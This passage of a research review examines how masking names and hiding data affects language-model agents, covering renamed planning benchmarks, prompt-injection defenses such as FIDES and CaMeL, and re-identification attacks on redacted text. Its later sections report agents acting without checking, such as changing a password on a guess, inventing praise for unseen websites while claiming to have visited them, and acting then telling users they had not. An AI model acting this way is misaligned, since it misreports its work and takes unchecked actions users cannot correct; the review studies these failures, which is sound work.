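Masking sometimes helped. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, four models improved by one to eight points. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names can trigger false associations from training and that placeholders prevent this. Their figures show GPT-4o mini falling from 0.61 to 0.60, although they write that no model got worse on this benchmark.

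### Planning with meaningless names

The planning problems of Corrêa and colleagues are closer to an agent's work, because the model must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Each problem lists the available actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The first rule below is a simplified example of what a delivery problem might contain. The second is the same rule with its names replaced by random strings.

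```
drive(truck, from, to)   allowed if: at(truck, from), road(from, to)
                         result:     at(truck, to)

qzv(m, k, j)             allowed if: hbw(m, k), xue(k, j)
                         result:     hbw(m, j)
```

The two rules allow the same moves. A conventional planning program doesn't use the meanings of names, so it solves the same problems with either rule. A language model trained on a lot of text about trucks and roads might do worse with the second.

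The researchers generated 360 new problems of eight types, gave each model one attempt at each, and checked every plan with software.

| Model or program | Solved with real names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
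| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1, an older model, solved 20 problems with real names and none when random strings replaced the names. Newer models in the same family did better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a prize-winning planner even when it had no meaningful names to work with. But overall ability doesn't fully predict the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer problems than GPT-5 with real names, yet lost a much smaller share of them when the names were replaced.

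Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done so well partly because it worked out what the researchers had hidden. In its written reasoning, it regularly recognised four of the eight types of problem from their structure alone, but never the other four. One of the four it recognised was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, even though the researchers had removed every word that might have given it away.

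| Types of problem | Solved with real names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | 104 | 97 |
| Four that it never recognised | 141 | 134 |

The model lost seven problems in each group, so recognition can't explain most of its success. These are small numbers from single attempts, and luck affects them. On one type of problem, for example, the model solved four more with random strings than with real names.

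The model wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The extra reasoning makes the agent slower and more expensive to run, which an operator who looked only at the success rate would miss.

Part of the extra difficulty may also come from tokenization rather than lost meaning. Models split unfamiliar strings into more tokens, and more unusual ones, than ordinary words, and *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) warns that this alone could lower scores after renaming. If so, [PERSON_1] should cause less trouble than a random string, because it is made of familiar pieces.

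### Names as labels and names as keys

The two studies conflict less once we account for the different roles names play in their tasks. Some names only show that two mentions refer to the same thing, while others let the model draw on knowledge that the text doesn't contain. The names in the planning problems are of the first kind, since the text states everything that `drive` or `qzv` does. "Europe" is of the second kind in a question from TruthfulQA. Asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, the model correctly named the United Kingdom. With "Europe" masked, it answered with a placeholder it made up, `<COUNTRY NAME>`.

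A name is a key if replacing it would change the right answer, much like the items Serenari and Lee counted as relevant. For example, when an agent has to check whether two medicines are safe together, the names of both medicines are keys.

The medicines example also shows how a stronger model can lose more. Suppose half of all pairs are safe. A strong model might be right 95 per cent of the time, and a weak model that has learned about fewer medicines 55 per cent. If the names are replaced with [DRUG_1] and [DRUG_2], both models have to guess and are right half the time. Masking therefore lowers the strong model's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the weak model's by 5. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any question that a model can answer only by recognising a name.

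When names are labels, all the information is still there, and a better reasoner is better at keeping track of it. We therefore expect stronger models to lose less ability than weaker ones in this case, and as much or more when names are keys.

However, the model's age matters as well as the type of task. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave 40 block-stacking problems to Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that Deußer and colleagues tested. They replaced a growing share of the words for actions and relationships with meaningless ones.

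| Share of words replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model lost about two fifths of its successes, roughly the same share as DeepSeek-R1, even though the names were only labels. So the models of 2024 were bad at working with labels too, which may explain some of their collapse on RGB. Because there were only 40 problems, only the difference between the ends of the table means much. The model never refused a problem or reported that it couldn't follow the words, but it submitted more plans with impossible or badly formed steps.

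Newer models still depend heavily on keys such as gene names. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a test in which models answered a small set of questions about genes without seeing the data. Three Claude models and two versions of GPT-5.6 got 85 per cent right. After the researchers replaced the gene names with arbitrary codes, accuracy fell to 22 per cent for the Claude models and 20 per cent for the GPT models. These figures leave out one question, which the models could still answer because they recognised the study from its background description. The models might have needed the names much less if they had seen the data, but an agent often has to rely on what it already knows.

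Financial researchers sometimes mask company reports so that a model can't use its memory of later events at the company. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues found that models predicted cuts in credit ratings much better from the original reports than from masked ones. Memory of later events didn't explain the difference. The masking had hidden informative figures and the identities of the parties involved, which also changed how the models interpreted the rest of the text. Wu and colleagues found similar losses with various models, tasks and types of text.

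Many everyday requests use the same name as both a label and a key. In a job application, the employer's name is a label when the model writes it in the address. It is a key when the model adapts the letter to the employer, because [ORG_1] doesn't show whether the employer is a software company or a university. A masking tool could add a short description of the employer, but this would reduce privacy, as Attic's more informative surrogates do. Planners that work with hidden variables use `$VAR1` only as a label.

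In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary prompts, such as texts full of personal details and configuration files full of passwords. A small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, answered each prompt with and without placeholders, and a judge model chose the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the unmasked prompt 75 to 80 per cent of the time. Agyemang and colleagues call this a modest loss, but the preference rate doesn't measure how much worse the masked answers were, so even tiny differences could produce it. They also don't mention restoring the true values before judging. If the judge saw raw placeholders, it may have marked down answers that would have been fine once the values were restored. The samples contained only 20 to 50 prompts each.

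### Misleading names and remembered problems

A false name can do more harm than a meaningless one. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small model to invent names that would make a planner fail at tasks such as fetching a key and unlocking a door. They used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed problem still had a solution.

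| Names in the problem | DeepSeek-R1 succeeded | o4-mini succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 93% |
| Random English words | 73% | 57% |
| Misleading names from the trained model | 14% | 16% |

Few masking tools would do anything this bad. The attack deliberately looked for words that would confuse the planner, whereas a surrogate like Joan Pryce plays the same role in a sentence as the name it replaces, Helen Marsh. But the result suggests that a surrogate's meaning matters. Replacing a children's hospital with a car factory would mislead the model in a way that a plain [ORG_1] wouldn't.

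The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each misleading name stood for before it planned anything. It recovered most of the meanings and usually succeeded when it planned with its own translations. It could do the two steps separately, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Agents that work with placeholders may therefore benefit from first writing down the information they have about [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2]. Unlike the general warning that Deußer and colleagues tried without success, this gives the model a specific task. It can't help with the euro, because the prices can't be worked out from the text.

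A model may also score well on damaged text because it has memorised the original. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, garbled programming problems by adding typing errors, deleting words or cutting off the end. They tested five models on 20 well-known problems and 20 that appeared after all five models were released. At the highest levels of damage, the models still produced 122 correct solutions to the old problems, about 14 per cent of attempts, but none to the new problems in 900 attempts. All five models solved one old problem from the words "Given a signed 32-bit integ", a fragment that leaves out what to do with the integer.

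The same habit can lead a model to answer the wrong question. The researchers wrote a problem that asked for the separate medians of two lists. It looked like a famous problem that asks for one median of two sorted lists combined, and all five models solved the famous one instead. Masking can lead to the same mistake. If it hides the unusual part of a patient's message, the agent may respond to the usual request instead, and its answer will look sensible.

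Corrêa and colleagues reduced the risk that models were answering from memory by generating new problems. Their best evidence against that explanation is Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the problem types it didn't recognise. A small loss on benchmarks that have been public for years may partly reflect questions the model already knew.

### Tests of newer models

Several studies from late 2026 include a test with hidden names, but none of these tests applies a privacy tool to an agent's everyday work. The strongest models now seem to lose little ability when the hidden names are only labels. Jang, Candan and Chowell (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification*, gave models the equations of an epidemic and asked which unknown quantities the observed data could determine. They then replaced the disease-specific names with neutral symbols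 such as x₁ and p₁.

| Model | Accuracy with original names | Accuracy with neutral symbols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% | 55.8% |

The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from an incomplete set of runs. Jang and colleagues can't say why GPT-5.5 improved, because the new symbols were also more regular than the old ones. The improvement is still encouraging for numbered placeholders, which are regular in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which handled nonsense names well in planning, lost four points here, so tolerance in one kind of task doesn't guarantee tolerance in another.

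In these tests, hiding context can also increase the number of attempts a model needs without lowering its success rate. In *ALBI* (2026), models propose a logical rule to fit a set of examples, receive feedback and try again. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini solved every task with or without meaningful names, but they needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds without the names.

Bad scoring can still make the loss look larger than it is. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) had models write formal descriptions of computer systems from English instructions. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28 to 18 per cent and GPT-5's from 9 to 7 per cent. But the checking software required exact names, many of which the instructions never mentioned. One task required a property called TypeOK, a conventional name that a model might well guess; after renaming, the required name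 was Octvcq. When the researchers checked only whether the described system behaved correctly, the loss shrank to about three points for Opus 4.8 and to zero for GPT-5.

Hiding names sometimes makes little difference. *ACED-Bench* (2026) includes questions about cause and effect that models had to answer by guessing, without gathering evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 45.3 per cent of the time with real names and 44.4 per cent with anonymised ones, so it evidently got no useful hints from the real names.

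In other tasks, strong models rely on names that seem to be only labels. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models can detect false politeness between characters in a story. The researchers consistently renamed the characters in 508 questions but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. One model that they had specially trained kept its score. The same model without that training and three larger models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points, with Qwen3.8-Max losing the most. The original names may have matched stories in the models' training data, or carried hints about the characters. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used much more of this reasoning when names were removed from its planning problems. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore lose more accuracy from masking than tests of the same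 model with reasoning would suggest.

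## What an agent does when its next step depends on a hidden value

A planner that sees only `$VAR1` in place of an email has to choose its next tool call without knowing the email's contents. This is harder than planning with meaningless names, where the rules still include everything the model needs. Engineers built such agents to stop prompt injection, but their tests also show how a capable model acts when it has to use values it can't see.

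### One model plans and another reads

In Willison's two-model pattern, a request to summarise the latest email takes five steps:

1. The planner writes an instruction to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The Controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The Controller puts the email's text into that request, sends it to a second model that has no tools, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
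5. The planner writes a reply that contains `$VAR2`, and the Controller fills in the summary for the user.

The planner doesn't need to read the email, because the same steps work whatever the email is about. Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the planner sees only names. The planner may see the second model's classification of a text if software can check that the classification is one of a fixed set. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad", because it would be complicated to build and worse to use than an ordinary assistant.

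*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and hides only the untrusted pieces in variables. In a list of bank payments, for example, the planner may see the dates and amounts but not the descriptions that people typed. If the planner needs more information, it can query a second model that has no tools, or it can reveal a variable and read the contents itself. The second model's answer is also stored in a hidden variable, which the planner must reveal if its next step depends on the answer.

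Suppose a user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and, if one of them asks for a meeting, to create it in the calendar. In simplified form, FIDES does this:

```
read_emails(number=3)                             → #emails
query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #emails,
          answer = yes or no)                     → #wanted
inspect(#wanted)                                  → yes
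query_llm("Extract the event details", #emails)   → #details
set_event(#details)
```

The planner receives only confirmation that there is a request, while the date and guests go straight into the calendar. A yes or no carries at most one bit, too little for an attacker to pass on an instruction. The second model can also choose from a list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 for three. The clinic's agent could handle Helen's email the same way, by having a second model classify it as a request for an appointment, a prescription or something else.

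### Tasks that work without looking

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final answer, would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. Let D be the set of possible starting states of the mailbox, the calendar and so on, and let S(d) be all the sequences that solve the task in state d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every S(d):

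```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅     (over all d in D)
```

A task is data-independent if the same sequence of steps is right whatever the hidden data contains. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the planner can pass on the variable that holds them without reading it. Summarising three emails is also data-independent, although some model has to read the text. The meeting task is data-dependent, because the agent should create an event only if the mailbox contains a request for one.

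The researchers sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks in which neither the planner nor the second model has to read any data, 51 in which only the second model does, and 20 in which the planner does. A planner that can neither reveal a variable nor question a second model should therefore complete at most 26 tasks.

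### What hiding did to the scores

FIDES can also block risky tool calls once the planner has read untrusted text. The figures below come from runs with the blocking switched off, so they reflect only the effect of hiding. "Hidden" means the planner could not find out what a variable contained. In these tests, the second model could answer FIDES in free text, because the researchers found that most tasks didn't need restricted answers.

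| Setting | Solvable without reading | GPT-4o, all visible | GPT-4o, hidden | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, all visible | o1, hidden | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 75.0% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 24.5% | 77.5% |
| Travel | 0% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 82.0% | 2.0% | 75.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 98.8% | 57.4% | 65.0% | 96.2% | 28.8% | 78.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 93.3% | 38.1% | 63.8% | 87.6% | 17.2% | 79.0% |

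Hiding values lowered GPT-4o's score by 27 to 55 percentage points, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. GPT-4o could query the second model but didn't do so consistently, and it sometimes confused one variable with another. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better with the same tools. With FIDES, it came within about six points of its score with nothing hidden on average, and in the workspace it did better.

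With no way to read anything, GPT-4o completed 43 per cent of the travel tasks, although none of them can be solved without reading. Across all four settings, it completed about 45 of the 97 tasks on average, when only 26 should have been possible.

### Right answers without the facts

Costa and colleagues found three causes for these successes: benchmark checks that were too lenient, tasks where the right response was to do nothing, and guessing. They don't report how often each occurred.

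In the travel tasks, the planner recommended the correct highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings or reviews. In a banking task, the user wanted to know the price of a New Year's gift. The payment descriptions were hidden, but only one payment was dated 1 January, so the planner gave that amount. This was a sensible inference from the available evidence. But if the user had paid the rent that day and bought the gift a day earlier, the planner could have given the rent instead, and its answer would not have warned the user.

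The agent also guessed in a more serious case, where a user asked it to change the account's password if there was a suspicious transaction. This time the planner was the full version of FIDES, with blocking switched on, and it could have revealed the transaction descriptions but didn't. It decided that a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success. If the planner had read the description first, FIDES would have blocked the change for relying on untrusted text, so the agent completed the task only because it hadn't checked. Developers who train or select agents by their completion rate under such rules could end up favouring those that act without checking.

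Hiding values doesn't hide how many there are, so the agent can sometimes succeed without guessing. In one Slack task, the user asked the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The channel names and message text were hidden, but when the planner requested each channel's messages, it could see how many variables came back. One channel returned an empty list, so the planner added Alice to that one, passing its name to the tool without reading it.

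### Did o1 stop instead of guessing?

The prompt for the hidden version told the model to reply that it needed to inspect the data, and then stop, if it couldn't finish a task without seeing a variable. GPT-4o evidently often ignored this instruction. o1's scores are closer to what we would expect from a model that obeyed. It completed 2 per cent of the travel tasks, none of which could be solved without reading a variable, and 17 per cent of the Slack tasks, of which 19 per cent could be.

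That reading is an inference, since Costa and colleagues never explain o1's low scores. They write that o1 performs well with hidden results, but their figures contradict this. Halting at the right moments also can't explain the workspace score, because nearly half of those tasks could be solved without reading the hidden results, and o1 completed only a quarter. It may have halted when it could have passed a variable along. The researchers had also tuned the prompt on workspace tasks with GPT-4o and reused it unchanged for o1, so the wording may have suited o1 less well.

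If o1 did mostly halt, its lower score reflects better behaviour in many of these tasks. Stopping to ask for the hotel ratings takes the user a little time, but guessing may leave them with a bad hotel and no way of knowing why. AgentDojo gives credit for stopping in only a few tasks, such as one where the user wants to pay a bill "like last month" and the planner can't see last month's payment.

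### Letting the planner look when it has to

PRUDENTIA, a later Microsoft system described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), tells the planner which tool calls the security rules would block. Before the planner reveals a variable, it must write down why it needs to see it and what it will do next. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a text. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

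The researchers reran AgentDojo with newer models. For the table, they assumed that the user approves every action the agent asks about, so the results measure only whether the agent can do the task.

| Model | All visible | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

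For the three reasoning models, hiding untrusted text no longer lowers the completion rate, as long as the planner may reveal what it needs. It is less clear whether hiding the text explains any increase in the rate, because results varied by several points between runs and the more elaborate designs also give the model more chances to think. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA averaged 7.9 turns per banking task, compared with 2.6 when everything was visible.

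The larger benefit was that the agent interrupted its user less often. GPT-5 completed 72.7 per cent of the tasks without asking for approval when it used PRUDENTIA, and 57.1 per cent with FIDES. The agent that saw everything completed 35.1 per cent this way, because it had to ask before every action with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared secure agents working alone with ordinary agents that needed no permission, which made hiding context look more harmful to performance than it was.

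### A plan written before any data arrives

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further than FIDES by never showing the planner the hidden values. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool has run. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. This repairs a weakness in the two-model pattern. If the second model extracts Bob's address from an email, a stranger's text in that email could make it return a different address. Because CaMeL tracks the address to an untrusted source, it can prompt the user before sending anything there.

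The design may also help with privacy. The planner's provider receives only the user's request, and the reading is easy enough for a small model to do on the user's own machine.

A program can contain an "if", so CaMeL can handle the meeting task even though it is data-dependent. Simplified, the program would be:

```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
if ask_reader("Is there a meeting request?", emails):
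    set_event(ask_reader("Extract the event details", emails))
```

The interpreter follows whichever branch applies, without showing the planner which one it took. This works because both outcomes were predictable when the planner wrote the program. The planner couldn't write such a program for "complete the tasks due today in my to-do list", because those tasks might require any tool.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents perform when they plan without seeing hidden values. It tests five models on 112 tasks from a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, in which a main agent delegates work to four specialists. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points, so the other three lost about 27.

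With ordinary CaMeL, a main agent may copy text from an email into its instructions to a specialist agent, whose planner then treats the text as an order from its user. The study also introduces multi-CaMeL, which prevents this by sending instructions and data separately, so the specialist's planner never sees the data. This lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The difference between the two versions was within the margin of error for every model.

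Better models are better at planning without seeing the data, but even the best performed considerably worse that way. GPT-5 lost no performance with FIDES, which does let the planner look at the data, so much of the remaining loss may come from never seeing the data rather than from the system's complexity. The two studies used different benchmarks, so this comparison is loose, but the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined support the same explanation. Most happened because the planner had settled on its steps too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a tool's result can add another step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow its program. It also can't look at a result to check its format, so the researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format before the agents worked reasonably well.

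Other failures were silent errors. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and instead returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The main agent's program, written long before, used this data as if it were correct.

A planner may invent content it hasn't seen, as one run in the paper's appendix shows. The user asked the agent to send Dora and Eve feedback based on their websites. The planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the feedback into its program before the agent had opened either site. The message to Dora began by praising her page: "I was very impressed with the clean design and user-friendly interface." Apart from text planted by the testers, the page had only two sentences, one identifying it as Dora's site and one giving her email address. The agent then told the user that it had visited both sites and sent the feedback. Peters-Gill and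 colleagues present the run as a completed task. Hiding the pages from the planner made the invention possible but didn't force it, since the program could have asked the second model to write comments from the pages.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

Studies of ordinary agents suggest that the tendency to invent feedback or pick hotels blind is not limited to cases with hidden variables. Hidden variables might still contribute to it, since the planner knows that a value exists and may expect its plan to succeed.

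*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is complete, and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop or ask. In one group of pairs, the change removes a detail that the agent needs. The table gives some of the 17 models' results on this group, counting only pairs in which the model succeeded at the complete task.

| Model | Stopped or asked when a detail was missing |
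|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.9% |

Even the best model failed about a quarter of the time. Each group has fewer than 40 pairs and each model had one attempt, so small differences between models mean little. Across all types of task, the agents stopped properly in 59.9 per cent of the runs in which they should have. In another 17.8 per cent they took no wrong action but didn't tell the user why, which would leave a patient waiting for an appointment that nobody had booked. In 19.7 per cent they went ahead, and in 2.6 per cent they acted and then told the user that they hadn't.

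When a model did well on the complete version of a task, it tended to do slightly worse at stopping on the version that called for it, with an average within-model correlation of −0.10. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had already returned that reason, so an operator can't assume that an agent will act on the real data once it has been shown it.

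Other studies have found that agents make up missing details. *System 1 agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with a simpler local method. In one test, even the most accurate language-model setting invented the missing value in 27.6 per cent of cases. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two benchmarks, one with everyday apps and one with simulated household chores. The agent had acted before finding out something it needed in 11 of the app failures and 8 of the household ones. According to the analysis, agents treat looking things up as optional when they are already confident, even without good reason.

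These tests all omit information, whereas masking replaces it with a label. A label such as [DATE_OF_BIRTH_1] may make the gap harder for an agent to notice, because it sits where a date should be, or easier, because it shows what kind of information is missing and that somebody has it.

When an agent fills in missing information, the harm depends partly on whether it tells the user. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user who could answer questions. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing details without asking or saying so. In the paper's example, a traveller who relies on public transport books a room and then discovers that the agent's plan assumed a car. If the clinic's agent books the doctor without seeing a birth date, it could say that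 it assumed the patient was under sixty, so that the receptionist can correct a mistake before the patient arrives.

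## Whether secrets leak through missed names or through the remaining text

The clinic could protect Helen Marsh by buying a better detector or by rewriting her email so that nobody recognises the lighthouse. The better choice depends on how secrets usually leak. Maier and colleagues argue that they leak through the names a detector misses, and that combining enough detectors makes masked clinical text very safe. Lermen and colleagues argue that a model can often identify someone from the details around the names.

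Both sets of results can be correct because the two groups tested different attackers on text with different details hidden. Maier and colleagues masked nearly every name, but none of their attackers could search the web. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent web search, but left details such as universities and coworkers' names in the text.

Studies also differ in what they count as the secret. It may be the masked words, the writer's identity, or a fact such as a diagnosis or a planned sale. Masking can protect one of these without protecting the others.

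### Filling in the blanks

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tried to recover the missing words. Their attack has three steps:

1. Search software picks the 100 background documents that best match the masked text.
2. A second program finds the passages in them that seem most useful for filling one particular blank.
3. A language model reads those passages and the words around the blank, then writes its guess.

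The attack repeats the last two steps until no blanks remain. The researchers tried it on 127 judgments from the collection of Pilán and colleagues. People had marked the identifiers in these judgments by hand, so missed names should have little effect on the results. The table shows how often a small model trained for the task restored the exact original words.

| What the attacker could search | Direct identifiers restored | Quasi-identifiers restored |
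|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.9% |
| Related documents | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Related documents and other unmasked judgments | 0.8% | 15.4% |
| All of these and the original judgment | 28.6% | 68.9% |

The last row describes an attacker whose collection of documents includes the original. Without the original, the attack recovered almost no names or case numbers, but it did recover some of the dates, places and other details. These figures probably understate what an attacker could do now, because both models in the study were small and neither could plan its own searches.

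The researchers also had software rank all 127 applicants by how well each fitted a masked judgment. The right name came in the top ten 28 per cent of the time before the attack filled any blanks, compared with 8 per cent expected by chance. Filling the blanks from related documents raised this to between 32 and 33 per cent. The text outside the blanks evidently carried some information about identity, and recovering hidden words added little.

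*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) uses judgments from the same collection to compare the two kinds of identifier. A classifier rated how sensitive each text seemed. Masking only direct identifiers lowered the average rating by 0.34 points, masking only quasi-identifiers lowered it by 0.23, and masking both lowered it by 1.86. If the ratings are a fair guide, masking one kind achieves little unless the other is masked too. But the ratings measure how sensitive a text looks to a model, and nobody tried to recover the hidden information from the masked texts.

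### Replacing words at random

Another way to mask text is to change words at random, under a rule that limits how much the result can reveal. The usual rule is called differential privacy. Suppose the clinic's software sometimes swaps a patient's town for another of the eight towns it serves. Let M be the random procedure, x and x′ any two towns the patient might really live in, and z the town that the software prints. The rule is:

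```
P(M(x) = z)  ≤  e^ε × P(M(x′) = z)
```

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the software could print the true town 28 per cent of the time and each of the other seven about 10 per cent of the time. If the towns have equal numbers of patients, a reader who sees "Whitby" learns only that Whitby is 2.7 times as likely as any other town to be the true one. With a budget of 3, the software could print the true town 74 per cent of the time, so the text would be more useful but reveal more.

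Budgets add up across words, so a 200-word message with a budget of 1 per word has a total budget of 200, and e²⁰⁰ is so large that the limit rules out very little. Many methods for text also use a looser rule that multiplies ε by the distance in meaning between two words, which makes "Whitby" hard to tell from "Scarborough" but easier to tell from "Tuesday".

These methods often treat each word separately, so altered words can look out of place beside the unchanged ones. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could use such clues. They showed each model three pairs of altered and original texts, then asked it to reconstruct the original of another altered text.

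The results depended heavily on the budget. One email from the Enron collection began "talked to karen" and later discussed a weekend in Bolinas. With a budget of 1 per word, the opening became "tabloid collingwood mules", and GPT-4o mini turned the email into a story about celebrating Collingwood fans. With a budget of 20, "Karen" and "Bolinas" both remained in the text, and the model wrote a readable email but got several of the plans wrong.

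The researchers measured how close the restored text was in meaning to the original, and whether software could tell which of a few known people had written it. They didn't count recovered words. For restaurant and shop reviews altered with a budget of 1, restoration raised the similarity from 0.17 to 0.24, where 1 means identical. With a budget of 20, it rose from 0.71 to 0.76.

The next table gives scores out of 100 for identifying the author, before and after GPT-4o mini restored the text. One attacker had trained on ordinary writing, and the other on writing treated the same way as the target.

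| Texts and budget per word | Attacker trained on ordinary text | Attacker trained on treated text |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1 | 20 → 11 | 74 → 26 |
| Reviews, 20 | 56 → 52 | 84 → 77 |
| Enron emails, 1 | 7 → 10 | 21 → 13 |
| Enron emails, 20 | 15 → 29 | 33 → 31 |

Restoration made authors easier to identify in the Enron emails when the attacker had trained on ordinary text, and harder to identify in every other case. This is probably because the model writes in its own style and changes the length of the text, which removes traces of the author. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that defenders run the restoration themselves before releasing the text. Restoration can't weaken the mathematical guarantee, because no computation on the altered text can add information about the original.

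This defence makes the text less useful. A classifier that sorted posts from a mental health forum by topic scored 72 on the originals, 63 after random replacement with a budget of 1, and 54 after GPT-4o mini had restored the posts. The test of the defence also measured only whether an attacker could recognise an author among people whose writing they already had. An attacker might still identify Helen from a lighthouse mentioned in the restored email, even if her style were hidden.

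### Facts that survive redaction

A company may care less about who wrote an email than about the plans in it. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well models remove confidential facts from 514 student essays, Enron emails and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. With help from a language model, annotators listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from these texts and marked the ones that broke any of 187 confidentiality policies. In one email, a man looks for a loan to build 134 flats, and the listed facts include when the land purchase will close.

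Eleven models masked the sensitive words in each text, and a judge model then decided which facts a reader could still infer. Masking removed between 36 and 52 per cent of the sensitive facts, with little difference between strong and weak models. Rewriting the text removed more of them, but it also removed much of the harmless content. When GPT-5 masked the texts, it removed 39 per cent of the sensitive facts and kept 80 per cent of the harmless ones. When it rewrote them, it removed 72 per cent and kept 49 per cent.

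Masking left about half or more of the sensitive facts in place, which supports the view that context reveals secrets. But an attacker would have to think of each fact first, while the judge was given the fact and only had to decide whether the text supported it. The judge may also have recalled some of these well-known emails from its training.

Masking may remove less for agents because they receive text a piece at a time. When GPT-4.1 nano had to rewrite each passage before it saw the next, it removed 55 per cent of the sensitive facts, compared with 64 per cent when it could read the whole text first. A sentence can seem harmless until a later one explains it, and by then the masking software has already sent the first one to the provider.

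### Company news without the company

Finance offers evidence on hiding identities, because researchers who test trading methods on old news mask company identities to keep a model from using hindsight. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so when given a headline from 2019, it might draw on the results that followed.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah" in about 280,000 headlines. They also removed up to twenty products and services for each company, because most models could identify the company behind a new iPhone without seeing its name. GPT-3.5 then classified each headline as good or bad news for the share price, and they calculated what a trader following its advice would have earned.

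Over the period covered by the model's training, the masked headlines were more profitable than the originals, although Glasserman and Lin had expected hindsight to favour the originals. Masking raised the average daily return from 0.107 to 0.138 per cent for a set of large companies and from 0.251 to 0.310 per cent for a broader set, though the second difference could more easily be due to chance. They conclude that general knowledge about a company distracted the model more than hindsight helped it.

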